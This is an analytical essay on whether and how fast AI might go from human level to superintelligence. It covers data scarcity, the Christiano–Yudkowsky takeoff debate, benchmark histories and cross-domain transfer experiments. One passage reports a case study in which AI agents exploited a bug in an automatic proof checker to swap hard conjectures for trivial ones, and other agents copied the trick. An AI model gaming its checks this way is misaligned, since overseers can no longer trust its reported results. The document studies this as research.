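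Reed next argues that AI companies lack the data for models to practise most things. Programmers put their code online, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to write it. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks there is nothing like GitHub, where programmers share code, for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group.

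He thinks better learning algorithms would not help much, because the relevant data often doesn't exist. Even a system that needs a thousand times fewer examples than its predecessor needs some examples to learn from.

Reed argues that the automated researchers couldn't make the data themselves either. First, they would have no reliable way to tell whether practice in a simulation was working. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. Second, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers reveal what they will pay for a new product only when they can buy it, so even a perfectly intelligent simulator couldn't look this up.

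Reed expects superintelligence to depend on companies using AI throughout the economy and collecting data from that use. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy on its own, for instance by running factories and recording the workers, but this would also take time and a lot of money. He doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible.

### Feedback and new concepts

Genewein and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, which they call the evaluation problem. Developers need frequent and precise feedback to improve AI quickly, and this feedback has to measure *general* ability beyond any human's. Nobody knows how to provide it. Without it, they write, a loop of self-improvement might stall or optimise for the flaws in its own tests.

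In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the method, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest things to check, so the problem is likely to be worse in management or diplomacy.

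Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to write new tests. They also suggest open-ended goals such as general scientific progress, but success at these comes rarely, which would make the loop slow. The evaluation problem is in one respect a stronger objection than Reed's, because it would remain even if companies had plenty of data. Records of how people run firms show human-level management but contain no direct examples of anything better.

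The abstraction barrier, Lerchner's hypothesis that current models can't form fundamentally new concepts, could also slow a system that only does AI research. According to Lerchner, concepts come from contact with physical reality, which a computer can't get by manipulating symbols alone. If so, AI would have to form concepts from raw data and test them by experiment. Software can't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of an organism, so AI might improve only as fast as experimental science does.

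This barrier is less of a threat to AI research than to biology. AI researchers study programs, so automated researchers in a data centre can experiment on them directly and produce as much raw data about neural networks as their computing power allows. If new concepts can come from that kind of experiment, the barrier might block the step from better AI researchers to better biologists without stopping the research loop. If Lerchner is right that concepts require a mind with experiences, more data would not be enough, but that is a contested philosophical claim rather than an experimental finding.

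### Replies to Reed

Reed's claim that the relevant data doesn't exist is too strong for many jobs. Court records, company accounts and recorded negotiations are incomplete, but a system that learned from very few examples could use them. People also do many things well the first time. A founder who raises money for the first time has no fundraising experience, and relies on years of dealing with people in other situations. AI could do the same if its skills carry over between domains. The best evidence on whether they do comes from transfer experiments, which test whether training in one domain improves performance in another.

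Simulation works better in some domains than others. AlphaZero could practice entirely in simulated games because the rules of chess are completely known. Genewein and colleagues also mention Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a very large set of automatically generated tasks and became a generalist within them, though the tasks followed simple rules. Markets are much harder to simulate. But Hayek's point also applies to human managers, who don't know what customers will buy before they offer it. An AI that guessed better than people and corrected its mistakes faster could outperform them without having the missing information.

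The best reply is that a superintelligence wouldn't have to know how to run a firm before it left the data centre, as long as it could learn on the job much faster than a person. Reed answers that automated researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing on a varied set of real problems. He points out that evolution had such a set when it produced human learning.

That answer is less convincing than the rest of his argument. Developers could leave all material on certain subjects, such as law or a family of games, out of a system's training and then measure how fast it learned them. Existing records would provide many such subjects, and a method that worked on all of them would probably work on some new ones. It might still fail where feedback is slow, because even an excellent learner would have to wait if a decision about a firm took two years to show results.

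A commenter on Reed's essay raises grokking, a sudden improvement in how well a trained network handles new cases. If general ability can appear this suddenly, the amount of practice data may matter less than whether training has passed some threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is. The commenter also expects companies to start with industries where AI is easy to introduce and to collect enough data there for general ability to keep growing.

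This second point weakens the assumption of an isolated data centre. AI companies already sell their systems to many customers, and the automated researchers would work beside those products and could learn from how people use them. Reed's claim is still partly right, because the signal would come from deployment, but the delay would be shorter. Chan and colleagues also expect the shortage of data to vary between domains. In AI research, agents can quickly test whether a change helps, whereas biology may need slower and costlier experiments. They think AI could become superhuman in a few narrow domains long before it does so in general.

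Together, the replies make it doubtful that every skill needs years of its own practice data. They are weaker evidence that a system could learn all the remaining skills quickly. Reed's argument is strongest for tasks with slow feedback and no agreed measure of success, and a superintelligence would have to be able to do those tasks too.

### Whether AI research is a narrow task

The specialised systems that mastered Go and protein structure prediction depended heavily on a clear score. A game of Go has a winner, and scientists can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one. Nobody has built a specialised system that masters AI research, perhaps partly because only some of that research has such a score. For example, if a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, it is twice as efficient, and a program can check this without understanding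 what the model will be used for.

The goal of making AI better at virtually everything has no such score. A research system trying to build a superintelligence must judge whether its latest model has become a better doctor, manager or diplomat. Either it understands those jobs well enough to judge, in which case it may not be very narrow, or someone else has to judge for it.

But judging a result takes less skill than producing it. The people who designed AlphaZero couldn't play chess nearly as well as it could, and they didn't need to, because the rules determine who wins. A narrow research system could likewise build systems that outperform it in other fields if doctors, managers and customers judged the results. That would require good feedback from many domains, but not an AGI.

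In this form, the research-only route is a serious objection to the causal reading, but it succeeds completely only if no AGI appears before the superintelligence. If developers fix the successors' weaknesses one after another, the best system will probably be an AGI before it is a superintelligence. Developers would then have built the superintelligence by extending an AGI, even though a narrower system did the earlier research.

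How long such an AGI stage lasted would depend on what was delaying the last domains to reach human level. If AI progress were ten times faster in every domain, a stage that would take three years at today's pace would end in less than four months. But if Reed is right, the last domains would be those that require real-world practice, and faster AI research would do little to speed them up. The AGI stage could then last for years, and people would probably notice it because the systems would be practicing in ordinary workplaces.

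## How gradually machines have passed human level so far

How long an AGI stage lasts depends on how fast the last few abilities improve from human level to far above it. Nobody can measure that speed in advance, but machines have already passed human level at many individual tasks, and the record of their progress in chess goes back to the 1950s. This history is relevant to an old dispute about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually.

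### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to build. In his view, an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, and the economy would grow almost as fast with it as with the better one. People would therefore have lived with very powerful AI for a while before the most powerful AI arrived.

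Christiano's version of this claim is testable, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing about 3% a year. Christiano expects it to double within four years (19% a year) before it ever doubles within one year (100% a year). He calls this a "slow takeoff", although growth during the four-year doubling would be nearly seven times as fast as today. British output followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution, which gives his view some support.

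Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that there is always a precursor, but that it may exist only briefly or do nothing impressive. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to fewer than one after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only days before AI that is great at it.

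The reactor shows that a tiny change in design can have a huge effect, but its reaction grows quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. At a growth factor of 1.001 per generation, doubling takes 693 generations. Generations of AI models currently take months, so crossing such a threshold would look unremarkable for a long time unless each generation was much better than the last or arrived much sooner.

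Yudkowsky also objects to using economic output as the measure. Laws and bureaucracy slow the adoption of new technology, so AI could become extremely capable before it had much effect on growth. This seems right, and it means that Christiano's test doesn't test the passage reading. AGI could exist for five years without an economic boom if regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts. Savant systems could also cause a boom without any of them being an AGI. Even a "slightly worse" superintelligence might not be an AGI, if it was worse because it was seriously weak in several domains.

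### The step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden gain is human evolution. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes the argument that humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier progress, and that AI might at some point do the same. Human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that today's chatbots may need only a comparable increase in scale to become as general as people, though they might instead need one new algorithm, or four.

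Christiano answers that chimpanzees are nearly useless at engineering because evolution didn't select them for it, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes the same objection. Evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and it's unclear that humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If evolution had selected for what humans are good at, it could probably have produced humanlike but somewhat less capable animals with chimpanzee-sized brains. Much of our success may also come from language and other ways of sharing discoveries, so the difference between one human and one ape may be smaller than it looks.

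Yudkowsky doesn't think this removes the problem. Evolution favored ancestors who could chip stone and outwit each other. It never selected for metallurgy or nuclear physics, yet the same brains could learn both. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he concludes that some small changes must improve performance in a great many domains at once, including ones that weren't selected for. AI developers might come across such a change.

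I think he is right that such changes are possible. This matters for the passage reading because the AGI stage could disappear if all the lagging domains jumped together. But the example doesn't show how fast such a change would be in AI. A few million years was fast for evolution, and nobody knows how to convert that into months of AI development. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply but reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

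The comparison of brain sizes is even weaker. AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reach AGI. They wouldn't have left a cheap threefold increase until the end. Humans also show that a species can reach human-level intelligence without soon going far beyond it, though people usually attribute this to the limits of the brain, which AI may not share.

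### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts reviewed several other arguments for a jump around AGI and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. One argument, similar to the idea of a savant system, uses the example of self-driving cars. A self-driving car has to be safe in every situation before anyone allows it on the road, and by then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety would jump when these cars became common. By the same reasoning, the first AGI might cause jumps in all the abilities where it was already superhuman.

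The reply is that people can use a machine's abilities before it can replace them completely. Drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive, so navigation improved without a sudden jump. AI Impacts concedes that this works less well for abilities people can't borrow. For example, a computer's fast reactions don't help a human driver who still has to steer.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) studied the history of other technologies to find out how common jumps are. It measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would normally have taken a hundred years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it represents at least a hundred years of progress, and robust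 if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out from it.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

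The most extreme technical example is the nuclear bomb. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But they also took a huge investment, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. It suggests this is because, in general, people who expect large gains from reaching a threshold will spend more to get there, until the cost uses up much of the gain. So Yudkowsky's view may fit technical measures better, and Christiano's may fit economic ones.

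The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a closer analogy for AGI. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919. Planes had gradually become much faster by then, so the first crossing raised the speed record all at once, averaging about four times the speed of the record-holding liner.

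AGI has a similar threshold. A system must reach human level in nearly every domain to qualify, so the first AGI could look like a jump even if no single ability jumped. But such jumps can be predictable. Grace says this was true of intercontinental missiles, which had to travel very fast to cover the distance at all. Anyone following the separate trend in rocket speeds could have seen that military payloads would soon cross the Atlantic much faster.

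A low rate of jumps doesn't make a long AGI stage likely either, because AI Impacts measures jumps against the existing trend. If the trend is steep enough, AI can go from below human level to far above it within months without departing from the trend. For example, AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend of the previous two years, because error rates had already been falling fast.

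### Chess, Go and image recognition

AI Impacts has also measured how long AI took to get from weak to excellent human performance. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a range from a beginner's Elo rating of about 800 to 2882, the highest rating any human had reached. A player rated 400 Elo points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points in their games. The figures for Go come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and those for ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, come from AI Impacts (2020).

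| Task | Human range | AI entered the range | AI passed the top | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to highest human rating | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to world's best player | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| ImageNet | untrained person to trained person | not given | not given | 3 years |

The dates are uncertain. The 1957 rating for chess comes from a graph without sources, although other evidence also suggests that the first complete chess program played like a beginner. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it would have had a higher rating. AI Impacts instead uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the point when programs overtook humans a year earlier, with the program Shredder. The programs' ratings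 come from a Swedish list of computer programs, so comparisons with human ratings are approximate.

Chess is especially useful because the record continues past the best humans. The top program on the Swedish list was rated 1631 in 1984 and 3558 in 2020. The top rating rose by an average of about 58 points a year until 2006 and about 47 a year after that. Progress didn't stop or suddenly speed up at the level of the best humans.

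We can use these numbers to estimate how long the equivalent of the AGI stage lasted in chess. An average player has a rating of about 1500, which programs had passed by 1984. If "far above human level" means 400 points above the highest human rating, the bar is 3282. At the average pace after 2006, programs would have reached it around 2014. So chess programs took at least thirty years to get from an average player's level to far beyond the world champion's. A different bar would change the estimate by several years, but it would still be decades.

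In Go, AI Impacts could establish only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. It uses AlphaGo to date when they passed the best humans. The May 2017 version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Progress may not have been even over the thirty years from 1987 to 2017. Yudkowsky says AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added little to earlier AI technology. If he is right, programs can cross the human range slowly on average and still finish with a jump.

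### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

More recently, machines have taken months to pass human level. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers checked the second test, ARC-AGI-2, by having between two and ten members of the public try each puzzle. At least two people solved each puzzle in the final set without prior training.

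Individual test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 72.9% by February 2026, so AI passed the average person within nine months. The highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* is 95.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2, listed on 17 November 2026. That is far above the average person's score but below the 100% that the human testers achieved between them. Whether AI has passed human level on this test therefore depends on whether we compare it with one person or a group.

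The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, are games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. People can solve all the games, and the organisers compare how many actions people and AI systems need. They tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

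When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI score was 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This sequence gives some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Mediocre systems came before the good one, as Christiano would expect, but OpenAI went from 7.78% to 62.7% in about eight weeks, which left little time to study any intermediate systems.

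The result also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The gap was even larger when Astra used little reasoning, with scores of 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the second.

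OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. A model can have an ability that barely shows up on a test until someone changes the software around it. This is a small version of the thresholds Yudkowsky describes, since a minor change produced a large gain without anyone training a new model.

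By late November, ARC Prize listed higher scores for newer systems, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which is clearly not its Standard result, so these figures aren't comparable with 62.7%. A news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, says that GPT-6.2 needed a special harness for its perfect score.

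Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Epoch now considers the test saturated, so newer models can't improve on it much. Company announcements also need some caution, since OpenAI's launch page first gave a rival's FrontierMath score as 87.8% and later as 78%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

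Human level is harder to locate on this test. Most people would presumably score zero, so AI passed the typical person with its first few correct answers, and its rise from 5% to 98% in fourteen months happened above that level. This suggests that AI can improve very fast beyond typical human level, at least in mathematics. But we can't say when it passed the best mathematicians without scores for individual mathematicians.

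### From single tasks to general ability

These cases cover ranges too different to establish a trend from decades to months in the time AI takes to cross the human range. The chess figure covers everything from a beginner to the best player in history, the ImageNet figure covers the difference between an untrained and a trained person, and the ARC-AGI-2 figure starts near zero and ends a little above average.

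The tests are also not a random sample of human abilities, because researchers choose tasks that are easy to score, such as chess games and mathematics problems. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and fixed, closed-ended goals, and doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. There is no score for running a firm comparable to a chess result, so if AI is improving slowly at work like that, we have no graph of it.

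Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it. Keeping the puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. According to Faisal, the winning score on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. If that is right, leaked answers are unlikely to explain the general improvement. But the contestants built systems specifically for these puzzles, so their success is weaker evidence of ability on other tasks.

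ARC Prize's list also shows that a model's score on one test can be a poor guide to its score on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a model called Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, both well above the average person, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

Most of these tests also have a maximum score. On ARC-AGI-1, the first in the series, two people scored 97% and 98% on a private set of puzzles, and many models now score 98.5% on another set. The scores would look much the same whether the models were slightly or vastly better than people at such puzzles. Chess ratings have no maximum, so they can show how long AI took to get far beyond human level. For most tasks, we have no record of how long that takes, although the length of an AGI stage depends on it.

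AI can cross the human range quickly in every task and still take a long time to cross it overall, because it crosses at different times in different tasks. Programs passed the best humans at chess in about 2006 and at Go in 2017, and AI passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 only in 2025 or early 2026. Even if each crossing had taken six months, all three together would have spanned about twenty years. The AGI stage begins only when AI reaches human level in the last necessary domain. If AI then improves in that domain as fast as it did on ARC-AGI-3, the stage could last less than a year, but at the pace of chess it would last for decades.

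## Experiments on whether skill in one domain spreads to others

Developers may not have to train a system to human level in every domain separately. If skills transfer well enough between domains, training in one will also improve the system in others, and its weakest abilities will rise along with its strongest.

The amount of transfer matters a great deal for a system that only does AI research. Suppose a typical human scores 100 at everything, and the system scores 100 at AI research but 40 at managing a firm. If each point it gains in research adds one point in management, it will manage firms as well as a typical person once its research score reaches 160. If each point adds only 0.3, its research score has to reach 300. With no transfer, its management score stays at 40 until someone trains it in management.

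If skill in one domain spreads strongly to others, a narrow research system wouldn't stay narrow for long and would probably become an AGI on the way to superintelligence. If each skill needs its own practice, as Reed argues, AI could be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others for many years.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Developers first produce a base model by training a language model to predict a large amount of text. They then train it further on particular tasks. Most transfer experiments vary only this further training. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is right.

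Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. But the models differed in size, data and design, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They took one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. These are some of the resulting scores, in percent:

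| Test | Subject | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
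| HaluEval | truthfulness | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four mathematics tests by 26 points. Its scores rose by 15 points in science, 11 in programming, less than 3 in medicine and less than 1 in following instructions. For each point it gained in mathematics, the model gained about 0.4 points in programming but only 0.03 in following instructions. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the differences between domains are large.

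Imitation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model more. On one word puzzle, the imitation-trained model ranked 390 tokens of its answer differently from the base model, compared with 15 for the reinforcement-trained model.

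Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got better results from imitation by training for longer. They used the same base model and about 20,000 mathematics problems, with solutions from the same stronger model. After one pass, they saw the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported. After eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered later, so a short experiment could end when they were at their lowest. Repetition seems to matter more than the number of training steps. With 640 steps in each case, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 problems.

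To find out what was spreading, Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, and its science score still rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. When they used the mathematics problems again but cut the long reasoning from the solutions, the score rose only to 48.3%. The model may have been learning habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends, which help with any problem that takes many steps. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the useful habits. Training on the long reasoning also had an unwanted effect, making models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

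### Better skills or better formatting

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons also gave imitation too little data. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used one correct solution for each. When they gave imitation the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, it transferred about as well as reinforcement learning.

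Their scores also raise doubt about how much of this is transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 8 points on mathematics tests and by 10 points on twelve non-mathematics tests. It would be odd for training in mathematics to help more with other tasks than with mathematics itself. Three of the twelve tests account for about four-fifths of the non-mathematics gain, and the average gain on the other nine was under 3 points.

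One of the three is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, where the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most of its questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. One imitation-trained model scored 1.1%, so far below chance that the grading program probably couldn't find its answers. Training on mathematics may have taught some models to state an answer clearly, and others to state it in a form the grader wasn't written to handle.

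The same problem may affect the harm that Huan and colleagues reported. Their imitation-trained model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, but Ren and colleagues' version scored about 75% on the same test after a single pass. The two models shared a base model and a source of solutions, so a gap that large is more likely to come from the testing than from a difference in the models' abilities. The gains in programming and science are more believable because Ren and colleagues also found those gains, and the scores didn't start near zero.

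### Which domains gain from others

Experiments with more training domains suggest that skill transfers best to subjects common in the text a model first learned from. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. Training on other subjects made models better at mathematics, programming and science, but they barely improved at logic, simulation or tables unless they were trained on them directly. Even within mathematics and programming, scores rose much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

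*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. Models trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on mathematics, science or puzzles mostly levelled off at around 30%. The other models may have scored lower because such logic problems are rare in ordinary training text. If so, much of the transfer between mathematics and science consists of bringing out abilities the model had already learned from reading about both.

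Skills can also transfer in only one direction. According to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), published models trained only on programming improved by 15.4% at mathematics, and models trained only on mathematics improved by 4.8% at programming. But on tests that require a lot of specialised knowledge, models trained on either or both got 0.3% worse on average. Training on knowledge-heavy problems did improve mathematics and programming. This weakens the case for the research-only route, because AI research is mostly mathematics and programming, while the other jobs a superintelligence must do require a lot of specialised knowledge.

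The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics often made models worse at programming, whereas Huan and colleagues saw an 11-point gain. The effects were small in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *ROSS* (2026), which describes a method of retraining models on their own earlier attempts, reports that further training on code changed the model's scores on three mathematics competitions by −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points. A model already trained heavily in both subjects may gain little in one from more training in the other.

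### When tasks get in each other's way

Training on an extra task can also make a model worse at the tasks it already does, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this when they argue for specialised AI. They cite Ruder's *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and a 2022 paper by Fedus and colleagues on the Switch Transformer, a language model that sends each piece of text to one of many specialised parts of its network. Neither is strong evidence that general systems must do worse. Ruder's paper surveys methods rather than reporting an experiment. The Switch Transformer's design saves computing power by running only a small part of the network at a time, so developers would have a reason to use it even if tasks never interfered with each other.

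Other experiments give more direct evidence that learning one task can interfere with another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) cites a computer vision study by Standley and colleagues, which found that many seemingly related tasks did worse when one network learned them together. In language models, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as judging the mood of a text and translating. Training on one task generally lowered performance on the other, and the loss was larger when both depended on the same parts of the network. *When Domains Interact* reports that a model trained on science lost 12.9 points in science after it was then trained on mathematics.

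In both of these language-model experiments, the model learned one task and was then tested on another that it was no longer practising, a situation in which new learning can overwrite old learning. A developer who wanted a general system would mix the tasks, which seems to do much less harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one trained on several domains. On 30 competition mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times, the broadly trained model did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* also found that mixed training matched or beat training on one domain.

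A model's size limits how much it can learn, however well its developers mix the tasks. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) explains that related tasks can reuse the same stored information, while weakly related ones compete for space, so some negative transfer is unavoidable when the model's size is fixed. But developers can make the model bigger, so the important question is how fast the required size grows.

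*ATLAS* (2025) measures how well a model of a given size learns as it covers more languages, and gives a formula for this. The exponent for the pressure on the model's capacity is 0.11, where 0 would mean no pressure. Covering ten times as many languages therefore raises that part of the formula by only about 30% (10^0.11 ≈ 1.3). What the model learns from one language also helps with others, which offsets some of this pressure. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, in an idealised case, the space a model needs to represent languages grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 languages to 100 would add as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

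Languages have a lot in common, so combining domains as different as protein folding and diplomacy could reduce performance more. Still, the results suggest that a developer can offset the performance lost to breadth by building a larger model, which weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' case that generality is impractical.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Correlations between benchmark scores seem to favour strong transfer. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, a pattern like the one behind *g* in people. Statisticians can measure how much of the variation between models a single factor would explain.

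Suppose that many models take three benchmarks, and the scores on each pair of benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. After rescaling so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, the correlations form this matrix:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. Here it gives all three benchmarks equal weight. Multiplying $R$ by the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ gives $(2.6, 2.6, 2.6)$, the same vector stretched by a factor of 2.6. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix and measures the variation along that combination. The total variance is 3, so this component accounts for $2.6/3$, or about 87%, of it. The other two eigenvalues are 0.2 each. With $n$ benchmarks that all correlate at $\rho$, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + (n-1)\rho$.

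*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The data cover 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, scored on twelve benchmarks that include science questions, programming and imitations of paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, so the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. If every pair had correlated at exactly 0.79, the largest eigenvalue would have been nearly the same, at 9.69.

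Other analyses also found one dominant component. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance between models, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks.

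Two papers describe exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second component, which its discoverer called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models are often strong at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between one programming test and one test of difficult general knowledge, although few models had scores on both.

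### Why correlation isn't transfer

Benchmark scores would rise together even if learning in one domain didn't help a model in another, because developers train larger and newer models on more data from every domain. For example, three models might have one, two and three units of training in both mathematics and law, with each unit adding 20 points in its own subject and nothing in the other. They would score 20, 40 and 60 in both subjects, so the correlation would be perfect and one component would account for all the variance. A model with three units of mathematics and one of law would score 60 and 20, but the leaderboard couldn't show this because nobody has built such a model.

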